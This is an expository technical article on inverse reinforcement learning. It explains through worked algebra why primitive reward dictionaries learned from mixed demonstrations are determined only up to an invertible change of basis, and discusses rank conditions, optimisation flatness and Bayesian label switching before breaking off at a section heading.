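# Why primitive reward functions cannot be uniquely recovered from mixed demonstrations

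## What is a dictionary of primitive rewards, and how is one learned from mixed demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent (a person, animal or machine) wants from what it does. The observer assumes that the agent acts to maximise a reward function, which scores states of the world or actions. Given recordings of the agent's behaviour, called demonstrations, the observer looks for a reward function that would explain them.

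Behaviour often serves several goals at once. Someone driving home wants to arrive soon but also to avoid the steep road, and the route reflects both wishes. We can model this by writing the driver's reward function as a weighted sum of simpler ones, called primitive rewards. A learner that sees only the trips can then try to infer both the primitives and the weights. But many combinations of primitives and weights explain the same trips equally well. Some differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of the primitives, while others differ in what the primitives mean.

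### Inferring a single reward function

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

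r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where r is the reward function and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from r and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell posed the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), with two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example, and finding out what a natural system optimises.

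Learning the reward function is more useful than copying the behaviour, mostly because copied behaviour stops being useful once circumstances change. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a city that shuts down a train line. Commuters who differ in how much they care about cost, speed and crowding will re-route differently, and a planner who knows their rewards can predict their new routes before anyone has observed them. Learning rewards also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application.

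Even a single reward function is hard to identify, though. Ng and Russell called the key issue "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent walks from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem of recovering a reward function as inherently ill-posed for this reason.

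Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it, so that no other value explains the data equally well. Primitive rewards learned from mixed demonstrations lack this property. With unlimited demonstrations, we could estimate a quantity that is identifiable but hard to estimate, but we still couldn't determine one for which two different values explain the demonstrations perfectly.

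Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms get around degeneracy by adopting a rule for choosing among the candidates, and Rawat and Rust sort the algorithms by that rule. Ng and Russell's own rule was to prefer the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. A later and now very common approach, maximum entropy, picks the policy that commits itself to nothing beyond what the observations require. It leads to an agent that chooses actions with probability

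π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing in the same manner afterwards. Such an agent usually takes good actions and sometimes takes worse ones, which suits real demonstrators better than perfect optimality does. But a selection rule only returns one answer. It does not make that answer the true one.

### The linear dictionary model

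*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), an early paper in the field, modeled the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance to the next vehicle. The designer supplies the features, and the algorithm only has to learn how the expert weights them. In the dictionary model, the learner must infer the primitive rewards and their weights together.

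Suppose F numbers are enough to describe a reward function, for instance one number for each state. A primitive reward is then a column of F numbers. Put K such columns side by side and the result is the dictionary D, a matrix with F rows and K columns. Demonstration i comes with a column aᵢ of K weights, which says how much of each primitive it contains. Its total reward, meaning the whole weighted sum behind that one demonstration, is

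D·aᵢ

and with N demonstrations one can set the weight columns side by side as well, in a matrix A with K rows and N columns. All the total rewards together are then the columns of the matrix product DA.

For example, Shehab and colleagues run experiments in a grid world with 25 cells, one of which is home and another of which has water. If rewards depend only on the cell, D has 25 rows and two columns. The first column has a 1 in the row for the home cell, the second has a 1 in the row for the water cell, and all other entries are 0. An agent with weights 0.5 and 2 has a total reward of 0.5 at home, 2 at the water and 0 everywhere else. In their version, a single agent's weights drift over time, so each column of the product corresponds to a moment rather than a demonstration, but the algebra is the same.

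Learning N total rewards separately means finding F × N numbers. The factored model has K × (F + N), which is far fewer when K is small, and it can use every demonstration that contains a primitive to help estimate that primitive. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of a Dictionary of Primitive Tasks* (Mangin and Oudeyer, 2013) compares this to a child watching a new ball game. The child recognises running, grasping and throwing, which it already knows, and attends to how the game combines them.

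The model is still in use. Tran and colleagues describe each of N agents by its own coefficients on k shared basis functions, though they apply the linear structure to the logarithms of the agents' choice probabilities rather than to the rewards themselves. They contrast this with older "multi-intention" methods, which sort demonstrators into a limited number of reward clusters. Clustering works well when each demonstrator pursues one of a few rewards, but much less well for mixed demonstrations, in which a demonstrator pursues several primitive rewards at once and a given primitive may never appear on its own.

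### From one trajectory to one cost function

Mangin and Oudeyer (2012) stated the ambiguity for mixed demonstrations in *Learning the Combinatorial Structure of Demonstrated Behaviors with Inverse Feedback Control*. They studied behaviours that people carry out at the same time, like speaking while smiling and shaking someone's hand, rather than one after another. They use cost functions, which an agent minimises. A cost function is the negative of a reward function, so their analysis also applies to reward functions with a change of sign.

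Their agent is deliberately simple. Its state q is a point in some space, its actions are movements in that space, and at each time step it moves to

qₜ₊₁ = argmin over q of f(q) + α‖(q − qₜ)/δt‖²

where f is its cost function, δt is the length of the step and α sets the price of moving fast. The agent wants a lower cost but pays for speed, and the compromise is to move in the direction in which f falls most steeply, at a speed proportional to the steepness. In other words it rolls downhill. It does not plan, so it can end up in a hollow that is not the lowest point of the landscape. Mangin and Oudeyer regard this as a useful likeness to real demonstrators, who do not always find the best solution either.

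The velocity of such an agent at any point gives the local slope of its cost function f. The statistician David Brillinger had used the same relation in *Learning a Potential Function From a Trajectory* (2007) to estimate a "potential function", a landscape of attraction and repulsion, from the path of an elk. *Modelling particles moving in a potential field with pairwise interactions* (Brillinger, Preisler and Wisdom, 2011), a later study of elk in a United States Forest Service reserve, gives the underlying equation of motion, in which the animal drifts down the gradient of the potential while random noise perturbs its movement.

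Brillinger's step turns this into ordinary linear regression. Write the cost function as a weighted sum of F fixed features of the state, with an unknown weight vector β. The features can be as curved as one likes, since only the weights have to enter linearly. The velocity at a point q is then

dq/dt = −λJ(q)ᵀβ

where J(q) is the matrix of the features' gradients at q and λ is a constant. Everything in this equation except β is observable or chosen in advance. Now take a recorded trajectory, compute the velocity at every step and stack the velocities into one long vector Y. Stack the matrices −λJ(q)ᵀ in the same order into one tall matrix Φ. The result is

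Y = Φβ

with the least-squares solution β = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY, so a single trajectory yields a complete cost function.

The formula requires ΦᵀΦ to be invertible, which constrains the trajectory. In a plane, each step supplies two equations, so 25 features need at least 13 steps, and those steps have to be informative. A feature whose gradient is close to zero everywhere along the path barely affects Y. Mangin and Oudeyer list this as one of two difficulties for an imitator, since each demonstration gives information about the cost function only near its path. The other is that each demonstration mixes several tasks, and the imitator generally sees a given mixture only once.

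### Learning the dictionary and the weights together

Their answer to both difficulties is to pool the demonstrations through a shared dictionary. For demonstration i, replace the free vector β with D·aᵢ:

Yᵢ = ΦᵢDaᵢ

Each column of D is one primitive cost function, expressed in the F features, and Yᵢ and Φᵢ come from the i-th trajectory as in Brillinger's regression. The learner chooses D and the weights aᵢ to minimize the sum of squared errors ‖Yᵢ − ΦᵢDaᵢ‖² over all demonstrations.

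When both factors are unknown, the problem is no longer a linear regression, because the unknowns multiply each other. Shehab and colleagues point out that such bilinear problems are NP-hard in general. But either factor is easy to improve while the other is held fixed, and Mangin and Oudeyer's algorithm alternates between the two.

When D is fixed, each demonstration becomes a separate regression with ΦᵢD in the place of Φ:

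aᵢ = (DᵀΦᵢᵀΦᵢD)⁻¹DᵀΦᵢᵀYᵢ

This has only K unknowns instead of F, so a trajectory too short to determine a whole cost function may still be enough to determine a mixture of known ones.

When the weights are fixed, the algorithm improves D by gradient descent. The gradient of the squared error is

−2 Σᵢ Φᵢᵀ(Yᵢ − ΦᵢDaᵢ)aᵢᵀ

The bracket holds the part of the observed motion that the current dictionary does not account for. Multiplying by Φᵢᵀ converts this into a correction to the features, and multiplying by aᵢᵀ divides the correction among the primitives in proportion to their weights in demonstration i. The learner starts from random matrices or any reasonable guess, then alternates. Mangin and Oudeyer cite alternation's good record in other matrix factorisation problems, but the method is not guaranteed to find the best overall solution.

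The dictionary D and the weights aᵢ enter the equation only through their product. If two dictionaries, each with its own weights, give the same products, they fit every trajectory equally well, so the quality of fit cannot distinguish them, whichever optimiser is used.

### Experiments on a unit square

Mangin and Oudeyer tried the method on a toy problem. The state is a point in a unit square, and the features are 25 Gaussian bumps of equal width centred on a regular 5 by 5 grid. The demonstrator has six primitive cost functions, and each demonstration mixes two or three of them at random and starts from a random point. A learner would need 5,000 numbers to fit a separate cost function to each of 200 such demonstrations, but 1,350 in the factored form.

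In one experiment, the learner saw 200 trajectories along with the mixing weights for each, which specified the tasks and their proportions, so it only had to learn the dictionary. The experimenters then gave the demonstrator and imitator the same weights and the same random starting position and compared their paths. The average relative error was 0.001127 on the training mixtures and 0.002675 on new ones. The second error is more than twice the first but still only about a quarter of one per cent, so the learner had not just memorised the combinations it had seen. These figures measure how well the imitator reproduces movements. The paper's evidence for the dictionary itself is a set of plots for comparing the learned primitives with the true ones by eye.

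Giving the learner the weights removes most of the ambiguity. If the learner doubled one of its primitives, it could not compensate by halving the corresponding weights, because they are fixed. The fit would get worse, and gradient descent would undo the doubling.

The other experiment hid the weights, so the full alternating algorithm had to find both the dictionary and the weights. In a harder test, the demonstrator performed a new mixture once. The learner inferred the weights of that mixture on its own dictionary, then tried the same task from the demonstrator's starting point and from others. Mangin and Oudeyer compared its paths with those of two other imitators. One had learned its dictionary with the weights given. The other, the "flat" imitator, used no dictionary and fitted all 25 feature weights to the single demonstration with Brillinger's regression.

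The paper shows example trajectories from this comparison but no scores, and explains that the set-up was only illustrative. It does report that the learned dictionary was very different from the demonstrator's.

This result may well reflect the ambiguity, but the paper also reports that Brillinger's least-squares regression did not perform well on the particular way of mixing cost functions chosen for the toy problem. The learner with hidden weights uses that regression to estimate the weights at every round, and bad weights would distort the dictionary even if the true answer were unique. The alternation may also have converged to a poor local solution. Comparing the products D·aᵢ with the true total costs could distinguish these explanations. If the products matched but the dictionaries did not, ambiguity would be the cause, whereas a mismatch in the products would point to a failure of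 estimation. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the experiment is consistent with non-identifiability but does not demonstrate it. The case for non-identifiability rests on the algebra.

### The diagnosis and the proposed remedies

Mangin and Oudeyer write that representing a set of mixed tasks as linear combinations of primitive ones is ill-posed and has no unique solution. As examples, they note that one can multiply a primitive by some factor and its weights by the inverse of that factor, or list the primitives and their weights in a different order. Neither operation changes any total cost, so neither changes any behaviour. They do not say that these are the only such operations. Shehab and colleagues, who factor their rewards in the same way, note that infinitely many bases are valid.

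The suggested remedy for rescaling is to constrain the dictionary's form, for instance by normalising the primitive costs to the same size. For reordering, it is to compare the learned dictionary with the true one in a way that does not depend on column order.

Mangin and Oudeyer then discuss ways to make some decompositions stand out from the rest, much as people pick out a familiar action in a complicated scene. One way is to use prior knowledge. A learner that already knows all but one of the primitives in a scene can attribute whatever the known primitives don't explain to the remaining one and add it to the dictionary. This would require an incremental learner, which they did not build.

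Labels from speech or other social signals are another source of information. The experiment with given weights is an example if the weights are seen as a very precise verbal description. Their earlier study on dance also used labels. A person performed choreographies that combined simultaneous gestures, such as one for the legs and one for each arm, and the system received the gestures' names along with the movements. It could then name the gestures in combinations that were not in its training data, although it could not perform them.

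The remaining proposals are constraints on the factors. Non-negative weights would allow a primitive to add to a behaviour but never to subtract from one in which it plays no part. Sparsity would favour descriptions with few non-zero entries. Mangin and Oudeyer cite work by Jetchev and Toussaint on robot grasping, in which a sparsity constraint on the task representation selected the few features that mattered for the grasp. They left all of these constraints to future work. Their next step, in *Feature learning for multi-task inverse reinforcement learning* (2014), was to apply the same dictionary model to reward functions in a grid world.

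## Which changes to the primitives leave the demonstrations equally well explained?

Mangin and Oudeyer named two ambiguities, rescaling and reordering the primitives, and neither changes what a primitive means. A primitive that rewards being at home still does so after we double it or move it to another column. These two belong to a much larger set of changes that leave the demonstrations equally well explained, and most changes in that set do alter what the primitives mean.

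Because only the product DA matters to the fit, finding the ambiguities comes down to finding all pairs of matrices with the same product. A small example shows most of what can happen. An agent lives in a world with three states: its home, a well and a stream. It has two primitive rewards,

g₁ = (4, 0, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1, 1)

where g₁ rewards being at home and g₂ rewards being at water. In one demonstration the agent has weights (1, 2), so its total reward is 1·(4, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 1) = (4, 2, 2). In another it has weights (2, 1) and a total reward of (8, 1, 1). Suppose, generously, that the learner has worked out both total rewards exactly, which is more than behaviour alone usually allows. It still has to split them into primitives and weights.

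### Size and sign

Dividing the home primitive by 4 and multiplying its weights by 4 gives the dictionary (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with weights (4, 2) and (8, 1). The total rewards do not change, since 4·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 1, 1) = (4, 2, 2) and 8·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (8, 1, 1).

In general, let S be a diagonal matrix with non-zero numbers s₁, …, s_K on its diagonal. Multiplying D by S on the right multiplies the k-th primitive by s_k, while multiplying A by S⁻¹ on the left divides that primitive's weights by s_k. The two operations cancel:

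(DS)(S⁻¹A) = D(SS⁻¹)A = DA

Rescaling doesn't change what a primitive rewards, but it changes what the weights seem to show about the agent's priorities. With the original weights (1, 2), the agent seems to care twice as much about water as about home. With the rescaled weights (4, 2), it seems to care twice as much about home as about water. Neither conclusion is justified, because the weights depend on the primitives' units, which are arbitrary. Weights on the same primitive can still be compared across demonstrations. In both versions, the home primitive has twice as much weight in the second demonstration as in the first.

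The numbers s_k can also be negative. Flipping the sign of g₁ gives the primitive (−4, 0, 0), with weights (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The new primitive penalizes home, and its negative weights turn that penalty back into a reward. Sign flips are a special case of rescaling, but fixing only the size of each primitive does not rule them out.

### Order

The order of the primitives does not affect the sum. Swapping the columns of D and the rows of A gives the dictionary (0, 1, 1), (4, 0, 0) with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). In general, D becomes DP and A becomes P⁻¹A, where P is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. With K primitives there are K! such matrices, one for each order.

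In this example, the swap exchanges the two demonstrations' pairs of weights. Someone who compared two learners by their weights alone would conclude that they disagree about what the agent wanted in each demonstration, although they agree completely.

Researchers in dictionary learning usually accept that primitives can be recovered only up to changes of size, sign and order. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) calls a factorisation "essentially unique" if every other admissible one differs from it only by a permutation and a diagonal scaling. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) calls two factorisations related in this way scale-permutation equivalent. This standard is sensible because each primitive keeps its identity, but the dictionary model doesn't meet it without further assumptions.

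### Mixing the primitives with one another

The cancellation of S with S⁻¹ did not depend on S being diagonal. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

DA = D(MM⁻¹)A = (DM)(M⁻¹A)

Each column of DM is a new primitive, a weighted sum of the old ones with weights from the corresponding column of M. Rescaling and reordering are the cases in which every new primitive is a multiple of a single old one. Otherwise, at least one new primitive combines several old ones.

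For example, keep g₁ and replace g₂ by g₁ + g₂. The matrix M that does this has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the columns (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The new primitives are

(4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1)

and M⁻¹A gives the weights (−1, 2) and (1, 1). They reproduce both total rewards, because −1·(4, 0, 0) + 2·(4, 1, 1) = (4, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0) + (4, 1, 1) = (8, 1, 1).

With these numbers, the agent's goals look quite different from those in the original account. One of the new primitives rewards being at any of the three places, home most of all. In the first demonstration, the agent strongly pursues this general goal but gives the home primitive a negative weight, as though it were trying to stay away from home, whereas in the original account it liked home. The behaviour is identical, but rescaling and reordering the primitives cannot turn one account into the other, because they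 cannot turn (4, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 1).

We can also choose M = A, since A is square and invertible here. The dictionary is then DA, so the primitives are (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1), and the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each total reward is now a primitive, so no demonstration mixes primitives. The agent has one goal per day, rather than two goals that it balances differently on different days. Whether a demonstration counts as mixed therefore depends on the choice of dictionary, which the total rewards don't determine.

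All the primitives above give the well and the stream the same reward, because they are weighted sums of g₁ and g₂, which both do. The set of all weighted sums of a dictionary's columns is its column space, and every change of basis leaves it the same. Here it is the plane of all vectors (x, y, y). The learner can therefore conclude that the agent never distinguishes the well from the stream, and that its rewards vary along two independent dimensions. But any two vectors in the plane that are not multiples of each other can serve as the primitives. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane et al., 2026) state the same invariance for models of language-model users' preferences.

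### Why more demonstrations don't help

A natural hope is that two demonstrations are too few and that a hundred would single out the right primitives. They would not, as long as the learner scores a dictionary by how well its total rewards explain the behaviour. Any such score has the form

L(D, A) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(D·aᵢ)

where ℓᵢ measures how badly a total reward fits demonstration i. In Mangin and Oudeyer's method, ℓᵢ is the squared error between observed and predicted velocities. In a maximum-entropy method it is the negative log-probability of the observed actions under the policy that the total reward induces. That policy can be a very complicated function of the reward, but the reward is all it depends on. Replacing D by DM and each aᵢ by M⁻¹aᵢ gives (DM)(M⁻¹aᵢ) = D·aᵢ, so every term of the sum keeps its value.

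A new demonstration adds a new term and a new column of weights, and the same M works for both. The table shows this for four total rewards, including the two we started with. The total reward is (4, 1, 1) when the agent gives both original primitives a weight of 1, and (0, 1, 1) when it cares only about water.

| Primitives | Weights for (4, 2, 2) | Weights for (8, 1, 1) | Weights for (4, 1, 1) | Weights for (0, 1, 1) |
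|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (4, 2) | (8, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (⅓, ⅓) | (⅔, −⅓) |

The last column shows that even a demonstration of a single primitive in isolation doesn't identify that primitive. With the primitives (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1), it looks like another mixture, with weights −1 and 1. The learner would have to know that the demonstration is pure, and it can't tell this from the movements alone. Watching the agent in a new environment doesn't separate the candidates either. It changes the functions ℓᵢ and may pin down the total rewards more tightly, but these are the same for every row of the table.

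The learning algorithm doesn't help to choose. If we put DM in place of D in Mangin and Oudeyer's least-squares formula for the weights, we get

(MᵀDᵀΦᵢᵀΦᵢDM)⁻¹MᵀDᵀΦᵢᵀYᵢ = M⁻¹(DᵀΦᵢᵀΦᵢD)⁻¹DᵀΦᵢᵀYᵢ = M⁻¹aᵢ

which is exactly the compensation needed. Whatever basis the dictionary happens to be in, the next step supplies weights to match. The same goes for a new mixture that the learner has to imitate from one example: the inferred weights differ between equivalent dictionaries, but the inferred total reward and the resulting movements do not. A test of imitation can't reveal a change of basis.

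### Is a change of basis the only freedom?

Every invertible M gives an equally good answer. There are no other equally good answers if the total rewards are known exactly and two conditions hold. The dictionary D must have full column rank, which means that none of its primitives is a weighted sum of the others. The weights A must have full row rank, which means that no primitive's weights across all the demonstrations are a weighted sum of the other primitives' weights.

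Suppose then that another factorisation with K primitives gives the same total rewards, so that DA = D′A′. Because A has full row rank, the matrix AAᵀ is invertible, and B = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ satisfies AB = I. Multiplying both sides of DA = D′A′ by B on the right gives

D = D′(A′B)

The matrix A′B is K × K. D has rank K, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so A′B also has rank K and is invertible. Writing M for its inverse, we get D′ = DM.

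It remains to find A′. Substituting D′ = DM into DA = D′A′ gives D(A − MA′) = 0. Since D has full column rank, it maps only the zero vector to zero. Every column of A − MA′ is therefore zero, so A′ = M⁻¹A.

The argument assumes nothing about the rank of D′ or A′. If the true factors satisfy the conditions, every rival with K primitives does too. Poe and colleagues use a similar step to recover a linear system that responds to unknown inputs. The true input matrix has full column rank, so the matrix linking it to any learned input matrix must be invertible. They then need the inputs to be sparse to show that this linking matrix only rescales and reorders.

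### Primitives that always occur in a fixed ratio

When the rank conditions fail, the ambiguity gets worse. Suppose the agent always gives water twice the weight of home, with weights (1, 2) in one demonstration and (2, 4) in the other. The total rewards are then (4, 2, 2) and (8, 4, 4), which are multiples of each other and so span a line instead of a plane.

Now any two primitives that sum to (4, 2, 2) explain the demonstrations equally well. For example, (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2), reproduce both total rewards. But unlike the true primitives, each gives the well and the stream different rewards. Every column of DM gives them equal rewards, so no M turns the true dictionary D into this one, and the learner can't recover even the column space of D.

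The same thing happens in a larger dictionary. If the weight of g₂ is always c times the weight of g₁, every total reward depends on the two primitives only through g₁ + c·g₂. We can then add any vector v to g₁ and subtract v/c from g₂ without changing any total reward. With 25 features, v consists of 25 numbers that no demonstration constrains. If people always smile when they shake hands, an observer can't tell how much of their reward comes from the smile and how much from the handshake.

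With two primitives, a single demonstration with a different ratio restores the weight matrix's full row rank. With K primitives, the learner needs K demonstrations whose weight columns are linearly independent. Mangin and Oudeyer's toy problem mixes its primitives at random, so a fixed ratio is very unlikely there and probably doesn't explain why the learned dictionary differed so much from the true one.

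Real demonstrators may weight the primitives in a nearly fixed ratio, and then small errors in the total rewards cause large errors in the recovered primitives. With weights of (1, 2) and (2, 3.9), even a learner that already knew the weights would have to compute the home primitive as −39 times the first total reward plus 20 times the second. An error of 0.1 in the value of home in the first total reward would shift the corresponding entry of the home primitive by 3.9, when its true value is 4.

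The dictionary can also fail its condition. If we add (4, 1, 1) to the original dictionary as a third primitive, the total reward (4, 2, 2) has both the weights (1, 2, 0) and the weights (0, 1, 1), because the new primitive is the sum of the other two. The weights are then ambiguous even for a learner that knows the dictionary perfectly. This ambiguity is unavoidable when there are more primitives than features.

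### Counting the freedom for six primitives

Mangin and Oudeyer's dictionary has K = 6 primitives. A 6 × 6 matrix M has 36 entries, and nearly any choice of them makes M invertible, so the demonstrations leave 36 continuous parameters free. Rescaling accounts for 6 of these, one for each primitive. Reordering accounts for none because it is discrete, but it gives 6! = 720 equivalent versions of each answer.

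Fixing the scale of every primitive and agreeing on an order removes 6 parameters and the 720-fold repetition. The remaining 36 − 6 = 30 free parameters correspond to the off-diagonal entries of M. Any multiple of the other five primitives can still be added to each primitive, as long as M remains invertible. These two remedies, which look the most natural, therefore remove only one sixth of the continuous freedom, and it is the sixth that matters least to what the primitives mean. The fraction shrinks as the dictionary grows, because rescaling accounts for K of the K² parameters. With ten primitives, it would be 10 out of 100.

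Counting the unknowns directly gives the same result. The factored model of the toy problem has 1,350 unknowns, but the product DA, a 25 × 200 matrix of rank 6, has only 6 × (25 + 200 − 6) = 1,314 degrees of freedom, which is 36 fewer.

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) describes the same algebra in neural networks with two linear layers, whose output depends only on the product of two weight matrices. It sorts the small changes of basis into rescalings, rotations and hyperbolic rotations. A small rotation of two primitives adds a little of g₂ to g₁ and subtracts the same amount of g₁ from g₂. A small hyperbolic rotation adds the same small amount of each primitive to the other. Six primitives form 15 pairs, so the 36 parameters consist of 6 rescalings, 15 rotations and 15 hyperbolic rotations.

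This also shows that the discrete ambiguities are connected to the continuous ones. If we keep rotating g₁ and g₂ in the same direction, then after a quarter turn the dictionary is g₂ and −g₁. This swaps the primitives and flips one sign, and every dictionary along the way is also a perfect answer. A six-primitive dictionary has 720 orders and 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, which together make 46,080 versions. While the mixing remains free, these versions all lie in two connected families, one where M has a positive determinant and one where it is negative. They become isolated solutions only when something else rules out mixing.

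### Flat directions and starting points

For an algorithm that searches for the lowest loss, continuous freedom means flat ground. In the example, let t be any number and consider the primitives

(4, 0, 0) and (4t, 1, 1)

with weights (1 − 2t, 2) and (2 − t, 1). At t = 0 this is the original dictionary, and at t = 1 it is the one with the primitive (4, 1, 1). The total rewards are (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1) for every t, so the loss is constant along the whole path. At t = ½ the first demonstration has the weights (0, 2) and seems to involve only one primitive.

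This flatness appears in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of the loss, every continuous symmetry contributes a direction with zero curvature. Permutations contribute none because they are not continuous. Kühn and Rosenow calculated these directions for a linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units, 3 outputs and 460 parameters. Its Hessian has 400 zero eigenvalues, one for each entry of a 20 × 20 matrix M, and only 60 directions have any curvature.

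They also asked what happens with a nonlinear function between the two layers. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, preserves the rescalings exactly. It breaks the other continuous symmetries only weakly, so most of the curvatures remain close to zero. The dictionary model has no such function between D and A. Its nonlinear step, from total reward to behaviour, comes after D and A are multiplied, so the flat directions stay exactly flat.

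Which of the equivalent minima an algorithm reaches depends on where it starts, because the gradient has no component along a flat direction. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, studies this for the loss ‖XY − M‖², where M is a given matrix and X and Y are the factors to find. If gradient descent adjusts both factors together in very small steps, the matrix XᵀX − YYᵀ keeps its initial value throughout. In dictionary notation, this means that the imbalance DᵀD − AAᵀ doesn't change during training.

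The simplest example has one primitive d and one weight a, both numbers, whose product should be 1. The difference d² − a² stays constant during the descent. A learner that starts with d = 2 and a = 0 ends at about d = 2.06 and a = 0.49, while one that starts with d = 0 and a = 2 ends at about d = 0.49 and a = 2.06, and both fit perfectly. With six primitives, this imbalance is a symmetric 6 × 6 matrix with 21 independent entries. It restricts the 36-parameter family of answers to a 15-parameter one, and the path of the descent determines which of those answers the learner reaches.

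Two runs can therefore return different dictionaries without either having gone wrong. Josz notes that every local minimum of the loss ‖XY − M‖² is global when X has enough columns to fit M exactly, so both runs can reach an exact fit. That guarantee doesn't cover Mangin and Oudeyer's loss, where a run can also get stuck at a worse solution.

Performance helps to tell these situations apart because equivalent dictionaries perform equally well. If the quality of imitation changes from run to run, a change of basis can't be the reason. In their 2014 work on grid worlds, Mangin and Oudeyer reported that gradient descent was quite sensitive to initial conditions. They found it effective to learn a separate reward for each task first, extract the main directions of variation with principal component analysis, and start the dictionary from those. Starting there can keep the search away from poor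 solutions. It also steers the search towards some of the equivalent dictionaries over others, but principal component analysis makes the starting directions perpendicular, and the demonstrator's primitives may not be.

### Label switching in Bayesian methods

A Bayesian learner multiplies a prior distribution over dictionaries and weights by the likelihood of the data to obtain a posterior distribution, which it usually explores by drawing random samples. The posterior contains all the equivalent answers instead of a single best dictionary, but it is difficult to summarise.

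If the prior treats all primitives alike, the posterior density is the same for every reordering of a given answer. A sampler that explores the posterior thoroughly will sometimes put the home primitive in the first column and sometimes in the second, a behavior statisticians call label switching. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) explains that in mixture models, where the labels belong to clusters, this symmetry gives every component's parameters the same marginal posterior distribution.

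In the example, suppose that half of the samples have the primitives in the order g₁, g₂ and the other half in the order g₂, g₁. The average of the first column is

½·(4, 0, 0) + ½·(0, 1, 1) = (2, ½, ½)

and the average of the second column is the same. Home and water have blurred into one primitive that appears twice. The average weights are (1½, 1½) for both demonstrations. Multiplying the averages gives a total reward of (6, 1½, 1½) for each demonstration, which is wrong for both and hides the difference between them, even though every single sample had both total rewards exactly right. If the signs switch too, the average primitives are zero.

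Averaging the products instead of the factors avoids the problem, because each sample's product is (4, 2, 2) for one demonstration and (8, 1, 1) for the other. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras, 2020) makes this distinction for factor analysis, a statistical model that also explains data as the product of an unknown matrix and unknown coefficients. The ambiguity does not affect predictions, but it makes posterior means and credible intervals for the matrix entries meaningless.

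*Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson, 2021) uses a model with less freedom than the reward dictionary. It assumes that the coefficients are independent and have equal variance, so the matrix M must preserve lengths and angles. For six factors, this reduces M's continuous parameters from 36 to 15, which is still enough freedom to ruin the averages. The paper plots a single entry of the sampled matrix over a sampling run. The raw samples show the full rotational ambiguity, and rotating every sample to a common standard still leaves switches of label and sign. Without any such restriction on the coefficients, and with a flat prior, the reward dictionary's posterior would not be a proper distribution, because one could enlarge the primitives and shrink the weights indefinitely without lowering the posterior density.

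In practice, samplers don't always switch between equivalent peaks. *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis* (2021) counts up to 2ᴷK! of these peaks, which is the 46,080 found above when K is 6. Yet a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one factor while holding the other fixed, usually stayed at one peak throughout a run. To flip a primitive's sign, it would have to pass through a state where the primitive has changed but its weights have not, which fits the data badly.

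Averages from a run that stays at one peak look clean only because the sampler has visited a small part of the posterior. Another run may settle at a different peak, and pooling the two blurs the averages again. Matching the labels before pooling solves only part of the problem. In the 2017 work on mixtures, the entries of the components' matrices still jumped between positive and negative values after a relabelling algorithm had put the components into a consistent order.

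## What does behaviour leave undetermined about each total reward, and how does that affect the primitives?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows every total reward exactly and only has to split it into primitives. In practice, it must infer the total rewards from behaviour, which never determines them completely, and the error can differ between demonstrations. Some of these errors don't interfere with recovering the primitives, but others can make it look as if there are six primitives when there are only two.

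The running example needs some movement to show this. Let the agent walk from any place to any other in one step, or stay where it is. At each step it collects the reward of the place it is in and then chooses where to go, with a discount factor of ½. We also add a meadow, which neither primitive rewards. With the places in the order home, well, stream, meadow, the primitives are

g₁ = (4, 0, 0, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0)

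The two demonstrations keep their weights of (1, 2) and (2, 1), so their total rewards are (4, 2, 2, 0) and (8, 1, 1, 0).

### Perfect demonstrators reveal less than noisy ones

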